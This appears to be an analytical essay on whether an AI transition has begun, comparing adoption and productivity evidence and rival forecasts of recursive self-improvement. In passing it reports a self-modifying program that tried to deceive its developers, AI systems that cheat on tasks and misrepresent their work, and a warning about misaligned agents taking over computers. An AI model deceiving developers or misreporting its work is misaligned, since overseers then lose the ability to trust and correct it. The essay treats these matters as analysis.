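| Personal computers | Microprocessor, 1971 | Apple II and its rivals, 1977 | IBM PC, 1981 |
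| Internet | – | Commercial opening, 1995 | – |
| AI | AlexNet, 2012 | GPT-2, 2019 | ChatGPT, 2022 |

By this count, 45 percent of workers were using generative AI seven years after its first product. The internet reached 42 percent of workers after six years. Computers reached only 25 percent after seven years and took sixteen to reach 46 percent. Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI has spread quickly at work, but not unprecedentedly so.

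Both authors work for micro1, an AI company, so they have some interest in AI looking like a major technology. But the choice of milestones matters more. GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of text, and few people used it at work. If the count starts with ChatGPT instead, AI reached 45 percent of workers in three and a half years, much faster than the internet did.

The comparison with personal computers is more robust. AI took nine fewer years than computers to reach about 45 percent of workers, counting from each technology's first product. The lead is between eight and nine years when counting from the breakthrough or the mass standard. But all three counts begin computing with the microprocessor, although firms had used mainframes since the 1950s. They also begin AI in 2012, although researchers founded the field in 1956.

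Esposito and Zhang also find that the wait between breakthrough and product has shortened, from fourteen years for electricity to six each for computing and AI. This finding depends on treating Niagara as electricity's first usable product. Jovanovic and Rousseau instead use Pearl Street, which came only three years after Edison's lamp and would give electricity the shortest wait of the three technologies.

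The comparison also mixes measures of adoption. The figures for computers and AI are the share of people who use the technology at all, but the figure for electricity is its share of factory power, which was about 10 percent eight years after Niagara. AI's share of working hours was 5.7 percent about six years after GPT-2, so by amount of work, AI looks much closer to electricity than to the internet. Most office workers also already had a computer and an internet connection, an advantage the earlier technologies lacked. Workers could start using a chatbot without anyone installing equipment or redesigning an office, so a high share of users may represent less change inside firms than it did for computers.

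Esposito and Zhang looked for that change in employment. Across 72 American industries, they compared job gains and losses between late 2022 and early 2026 with how much of each industry's work language models could affect. At workplaces that predated ChatGPT, more exposed industries lost more jobs, by 1.1 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. There was no clear pattern at new workplaces either.

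Esposito and Zhang's model gives a reason to expect so small an effect. If AI suddenly made computing 50 percent more efficient and new projects easier to start, total paid hours would fall by 4.6 percent at once. If the efficiency gain were spread over seven years, hours would never fall by more than about 0.2 percent, because growing firms and new products would replace most of the lost work during that time. The data rule out a sudden shock of that size, but Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that a slow transition and no effect at all would look the same in payroll figures so far.

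### Did the gains arrive in 2025?

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, thinks the gains from AI have begun. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that he put American productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the previous decade's average of 1.4 percent. He argued that firms were moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", when their earlier reorganisation starts to raise measured output. He also co-founded Workhelix, which helps companies adopt AI.

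The Economist estimated productivity growth of about 1.9 percent for the same year, slightly below the long-run average. Both estimates came before the official productivity figures for 2025, which statisticians can revise for years. Brynjolfsson had cited output growth of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter, but the figure released on 20 February 2026 was an annual rate of 1.4 percent.

That difference is about 0.6 percent of the quarter's output. It would lower growth from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 by 0.6 percentage points, but growth in average output for the whole year by less than 0.2 points. The weaker quarter therefore explains only part of the 0.8-point gap between the two estimates, though it does make Brynjolfsson's figure look too high.

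The Economist reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found underlying productivity gains close to zero once they excluded the effects of the investment boom. This is consistent with growth of 1.9 percent in output per hour, because workers can produce more per hour when firms give them more equipment, but it suggests that little of the growth came from using AI better. The economist Jason Furman estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90 percent of output growth in the first half of 2025, though he did not subtract imported equipment such as chips.

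Changes in employment could also have raised average productivity without AI. Tighter immigration policy removed workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, and temporary employment fell sharply. Output grew 2.2 percent in 2025 while employment grew 0.1 percent. A gap of that size is not unusual, since the two growth rates have differed by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

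The Economist also estimated AI's contribution directly, from how much its use grew and how much time it saved. The share of working hours involving generative AI rose by 1.6 percentage points between late 2024 and mid-2025. Studies in real workplaces find that using AI raises productivity by 15 to 30 percent on average. Multiplying the two gives roughly the article's estimate that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the past year. The Economist considered even this too generous, because workers may not use all the time they save productively.

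Time savings alone could explain Brynjolfsson's increase from 1.4 to 2.7 percent only if the share of hours involving AI had risen by 4 to 9 percentage points in a year. Reorganisation could add gains that this calculation misses, and his argument depends on them, but there is little sign of them yet. In a study by Ivan Yotzov and others, executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity.

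The best evidence for Brynjolfsson's view comes from comparing industries. Soumaya Keynes's *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, in the Financial Times, describes a Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis post by economists who asked workers how much time AI saved them. They compared the answers with each industry's productivity growth since ChatGPT's release, relative to its 2015–19 trend. Productivity growth had sped up more in industries where workers reported saving more time, and the relationship became slightly stronger with data for the third quarter of 2025.

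This is encouraging, since Nordhaus found no such pattern for information technology, but the industries that adopt AI first may have been about to grow faster anyway. Tera Allas, an adviser at McKinsey, could not find the pattern in British data. If AI were the main cause, there should be at least some sign of it in Britain, although British firms may have adopted AI more slowly.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. Keynes also reports a study by Jonathan Haskel and others that starts in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. Haskel and his colleagues estimate that making and using software contributed up to half of the increase in American productivity growth between 2012–17 and 2017–24. Much of that software was unrelated to generative AI, so the result is better evidence of a long build-up in computing than of a sudden gain from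 chatbots.

Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis in June 2026, judge that AI's effect on total productivity growth has been small so far. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they find that the rise mostly began before generative AI spread. The Stanford tracker's productivity readings were also still neutral in July. A small effect is probably the best reading of the evidence, though The Economist's upper estimate of half a percentage point would be slightly more than steam added in its best decades in Britain.

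The Federal Reserve economists still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, so they disagree with Brynjolfsson mainly about whether those effects had arrived by 2025. His view would be much more credible if productivity kept growing at well above 2 percent for several years after data-centre construction slowed, and grew fastest in the industries that used AI most.

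## Is the present a prelude or the transition itself?

People who disagree about whether an AI transition has begun are mostly looking at the same evidence. Some think it started in 2025 or 2026, some think it is a year or two away, and others expect it to take decades or think it has no distinct start. Few state a rule for dating it, so readers usually have to infer one from the argument.

### The case that it has begun

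Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can escape, so his claim is mostly about what has become inevitable. It resembles Open Philanthropy's suggestion that the industrial revolution was inevitable by 1810, and it is just as hard to check.

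Altman thinks the least likely part of the work is finished, because researchers have already had the insights that led to systems such as GPT-4. He also describes feedback loops in which AI tools help researchers build better AI ("a larval version of recursive self-improvement"), income from AI pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build other robots.

The feedback is his best argument, but he weakens it by describing progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks like that from every point on it. Someone could have said the same in 1990, so the curve gives no reason to put the start in 2025.

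His dated predictions are easier to check. He expected AI to work out novel insights in 2026, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, mentions that AI has since helped settle a mathematical problem open for 87 years. He thought robots able to do real-world tasks might follow in 2027. But people who expect a slow transition also expect AI to become more capable, so these predictions could all come true without showing that a takeoff began in 2025.

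Critics mostly disputed whether the change would be gentle, not whether it had started. Kahn (2025), in *Fortune*, thought Altman might be right about the event horizon. He discussed the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program that rewrites its own code and had tried to deceive its developers. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objected to the essay's reassuring tone.

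In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was still writing about what humanity was "on the cusp of" (Amodei, 2026). He thought world-transforming AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. By September, he had concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster "since roughly this summer". His explanation, quoted in Banyan Hill's *This AI Insider Is Sounding the Alarm*, is that AI had become much better at building the next generation of AI.

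This implies a reasonable dating rule, that the transition begins when progress speeds up mainly because of AI. METR's review of Anthropic partly supports him. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, and that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

However, METR's chart steepens around October 2025, well before the summer of 2026. Both dates could be right. METR thinks a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, though none of them can explain why it lasted. If so, one of those events caused the initial steepening, and AI became the main cause later.

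Anthropic's test is whether AI has doubled the pace of its research. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times its old level, slightly short of a doubling. But METR thinks the overall speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, which would put AI's contribution between about 1.2 and 2.6 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has met the test.

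Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that today's models cannot yet build their successors without people, but may be able to soon. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

### The case that it is close

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the start slightly later. Their co-authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research are not yet large enough to trigger one, but that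 newer systems are probably approaching that level.

People who say the transition has not yet begun have good reasons. AI systems still cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work and need people to step in. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Their case for "soon" starts with the number of researchers that AI could add. OpenAI can generate roughly 10^13 tokens, or pieces of text, a day, and a model uses about 5 × 10^5 on a task that takes a person a working day. That is enough to match the daily work of about 20 million researchers, assuming that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

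More researchers speed up progress for good only if they outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan and colleagues model this as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so A grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, even without more computing power.

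Earlier estimates for three areas of AI research average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of A takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

The evidence for those values is thin. Progress accelerates only if the ratio λ/β is above 1, and its central estimates in the three areas run from 1.2 to 1.9. But in two of the three, the 90 percent range extends well below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, which probably made the research look more productive than it was.

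The average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that λ is at most 1 in the standard theory because researchers duplicate one another's work. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would not accelerate. Re-estimating the model with λ capped at 1 would probably change β too, but the forecast clearly depends on a value of λ that the theory usually rules out.

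Ord objects mainly to how such models treat time. They usually assume that any growth faster than exponential is hyperbolic, but such growth need not be. If A grows at a rate of A·log(A), for example, it eventually outruns every exponential without becoming infinite.

The generation time, meaning how long an AI takes to produce its successor, is what matters physically. If it is always three months, ten generations take two and a half years, however large each improvement is. If it starts at three months and halves every time, all the generations together fit into six months. Ord shows that progress can shoot up towards infinity only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can now take three months or more, and that they lack direct evidence on how much this would slow progress.

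Ord therefore gives a good reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts. But growth could still be very fast without a vertical asymptote, and his argument has little bearing on whether such growth has begun.

His result also shows what Amodei's speed limit would do. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, so the generation time could not approach zero.

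Chan and colleagues want governments to collect data that would reveal the onset of an intelligence explosion, but they concede that defining one precisely is "tricky". Their wording, read literally, would include two years of progress in eleven months, which is only slightly faster than METR's estimate for Anthropic. They clearly mean something much faster, but they do not say how much faster.

### The case for decades

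Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, date the transition by its last stage. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, adopting them, and changing organisations to use them well. The stages move at different speeds, and they expect the last to take decades, as it did for factory electrification. Hospitals, banks and other organisations also have good reasons to wait for reliable AI, which can take far longer to build than AI that usually works.

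The adoption figures fit this view fairly well, since many workers use AI but few use it for much of the day. A bigger difficulty is that AI companies may not have to wait for anyone else. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital, has clear measures of success and takes place inside the companies that know the technology best. Progress could then speed up enormously while hospitals and banks were still deciding what to buy. Unlike electric motors, a very capable AI might also take over much of the work of reorganising a firm.

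Narayanan and Kapoor later discussed their differences with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts much shorter timelines, and the two groups published a joint statement in November 2025. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until a strong form of AGI existed, and that if such a system arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. They still disagree about whether that system is coming soon, and more historical evidence about factories cannot settle that disagreement.

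### The case against a new era

Carlota Perez doubts that AI is a new technological revolution. In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), she treats it as a major development within the computing revolution, which she dates from Intel's microprocessor in 1971. Her view is plausible because AI depends on the chips, networks and stored data that this revolution produced.

A technology can begin a new era even if it depends on earlier ones. Mass production of cars depended on steel and electricity, but Perez counts it as a separate revolution. If the test is whether a technology creates its own industries and ways of organising work, AI might pass in the 2030s, and historians could then date the start of the AI era back to 2012 or 2022.

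Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts there will be any visible break in economic growth. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated that AGI was about a decade away but expected the economy to keep growing at about its usual rate. He had looked for the effect of computers and smartphones in GDP figures and could not find it. He also thought self-improvement had been going on for decades, because programmers have long used software such as compilers and search engines to write better software.

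Patel replied that AGI would be different because it would supply labour itself, whereas earlier inventions were tools for people to use. He added that growth had jumped before, from a small fraction of a percent to about 2 percent a year around the industrial revolution.

Patel has the stronger theoretical argument, since growth stopped accelerating when families became smaller, and labour that people can copy removes that constraint. Karpathy is right that total output rarely shows when a technology arrived, but output can grow smoothly through a real change, as Britain's did during the Industrial Revolution.

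### One formula and a tenfold difference

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects the gains from AI to be modest. The size of his estimate depends on four inputs, which MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares with those in two later papers. Acemoglu co-directs the centre. The formula is:

productivity gain = exposed tasks × profitable share × cost saving × labour's share

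"Exposed tasks" are the tasks AI could affect, as a share of total output, and the "profitable share" is the part firms would find worth automating. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024. Anton Korinek and his co-authors used a similar one for three scenarios in 2026. They measure cost savings as a logarithm, so 0.80 means costs fall by 55 percent.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
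|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |

The tenfold gap between the first two columns comes mostly from multiplying three moderately higher inputs together, and labour's share hardly matters. If Acemoglu had used 60 percent for the share of tasks exposed and changed nothing else, his forecast gain would have been 2 percent.

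Acemoglu's inputs now look too low. Multiplying the first two gives 4.6 percent, the share of the economy's tasks he expected AI to take on profitably within ten years. By mid-2025, American workers were already using generative AI in 5.7 percent of their work hours. The two figures are not fully comparable, because some of that use may save little or nothing, but use will probably keep growing.

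The formula also leaves out what Amodei and Chan's group worry about most. It counts a one-time saving on tasks people already do and has no term for faster research or new products. A low result therefore cannot show that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, since the calculation assumes there won't be one. The formula is still a useful check on anyone who expects large gains from office chatbots alone, because they have to say which tasks will become cheaper and by how much.

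Yann LeCun, the third researcher journalists often call a "godfather of AI", expects further progress in AI, but not from language models. He argues that a system trained mainly to predict text lacks a model of the physical world and cannot plan well enough to reach human-level intelligence. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* (2026) notes that he took no part in the September paper Hinton and Bengio signed.

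LeCun's view implies that the important start date is when researchers invent a better method, and that current systems are precursors. Even if he is right that language models are too limited, he could be wrong about the start date. AI research needs little knowledge of the physical world, so language models might automate enough of it to find the missing method themselves.

### Who gains from which answer

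*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Investors will pay more for a company they think is leading a takeoff that has already started. Anthropic also has money at stake. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion in a public offering.

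A call for regulation can serve the same interests. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that regulating the largest developers would let them write the rules and keep others out. He has an interest too, since his company is much smaller. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model is some evidence that Amodei means what he says, because such a delay hurts its competitive position when its American rivals are only a few months apart.

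Chan's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Most of the others work at universities or research institutes. Korinek is affiliated with Anthropic, which hosts the paper with the three scenarios. LeCun also benefits if people believe him, because he has founded a company to develop the alternative methods he recommends.

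These interests do not make anybody wrong, and they do not all point the same way.

### Disagreements about words

Much of the dispute over whether AI has begun to improve itself would disappear if everyone used the same rule for what counts. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for any case in which AI helps to build AI, even if people do almost all the work. In his examples, researchers used AI to find better ways to train neural networks in 2016 and a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022. Others set a stricter condition for using the term or for saying that the era has begun.

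| What has to happen | Approximate date | Who uses a rule like this |
|---|---|---|
| Software helps people write better software | Decades ago | Karpathy |
| AI helps in any way to improve AI | By 2016 | Ord |
| AI tools make AI researchers more productive | By 2025 | Altman |
| AI becomes the main cause of faster progress | Summer 2026 | Amodei |
| Progress accelerates without more people or computing power | Not yet | Chan and colleagues |
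| A model builds its successor with no human involvement | Not yet | Amodei, for "full" self-improvement |

The same person could accept every row of this table. Amodei nearly does, since he thinks self-improvement is already under way but full self-improvement is still to come.

The word "singularity" causes the same trouble. According to Fortune (2026), Kurzweil expected human-level AI in about 2029 and the merging of people with computers around 2045. Altman uses the word for a gradual process that was already happening in 2025. The twenty-year gap between 2025 and 2045 exists mostly because they use the word for different things.

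Perez and people who call AI a new era also disagree largely about naming, because both sides accept that AI grew out of computing and could have large effects. Even Altman and Narayanan could both be right about their dates, because if AI follows the same path as electricity, a takeoff that began in 2025 could take until the 2040s or later to change most workplaces.

### Disagreements that evidence can settle

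Other disagreements would remain under any rule, because they are about what will happen. Chan and colleagues give mid-2028 as a tentative date for AI to complete research projects that take people months, and Korinek's scenarios run to 2030. The remaining dates below are reasonable times to check what has happened.

| By | Observation | Expected by | Surprising to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | AI completes months-long AI research projects with little supervision | Chan and colleagues, tentatively | Karpathy, LeCun |
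| End of 2028 | AI progress keeps speeding up in companies whose computing power grows no faster than before | Amodei | People who think experiments need ever more computing power |
| 2030 | AI has raised total factor productivity by more than 3% | Korinek's two faster scenarios | Acemoglu |
| 2030 | AI still plays a part in less than a fifth of working hours | Narayanan and Kapoor | People who expect AI to replace most office work quickly |
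| Late 2030s | AGI has existed for years and rich economies still grow by about 2% a year | Karpathy | Patel |

The 2028 result on computing power would probably be the most informative. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments are enough, the main physical obstacle to their forecast becomes much weaker. AI companies could test this now by checking how often methods that work in small models also work in large ones, and they could publish the results.

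Larger forecasts will be easier to check against productivity data than smaller ones. Acemoglu's estimate is 0.07 percentage points a year, far too little to detect in national figures whose revisions are larger than that. Korinek's extreme scenario is 2.1 points a year, which would more than double the usual growth of productivity and be hard to miss well before 2030.

Some predictions will be hard to score even after their dates have passed. In a statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic expected AI to have the abilities of a country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Nobody has said which test would show that AI had reached that level. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of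 dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If no such attack happens by September 2027, the reason may be that the agents were too weak or that developers trained and guarded them better.

A deliberate slowdown would complicate the tests for 2028 in the same way. If Congress requires a 90-day wait before each new model can help build the next, progress could miss the forecast dates even if Chan and colleagues were right about λ and β. Forecasters should therefore say now what they expect with and without such a law.
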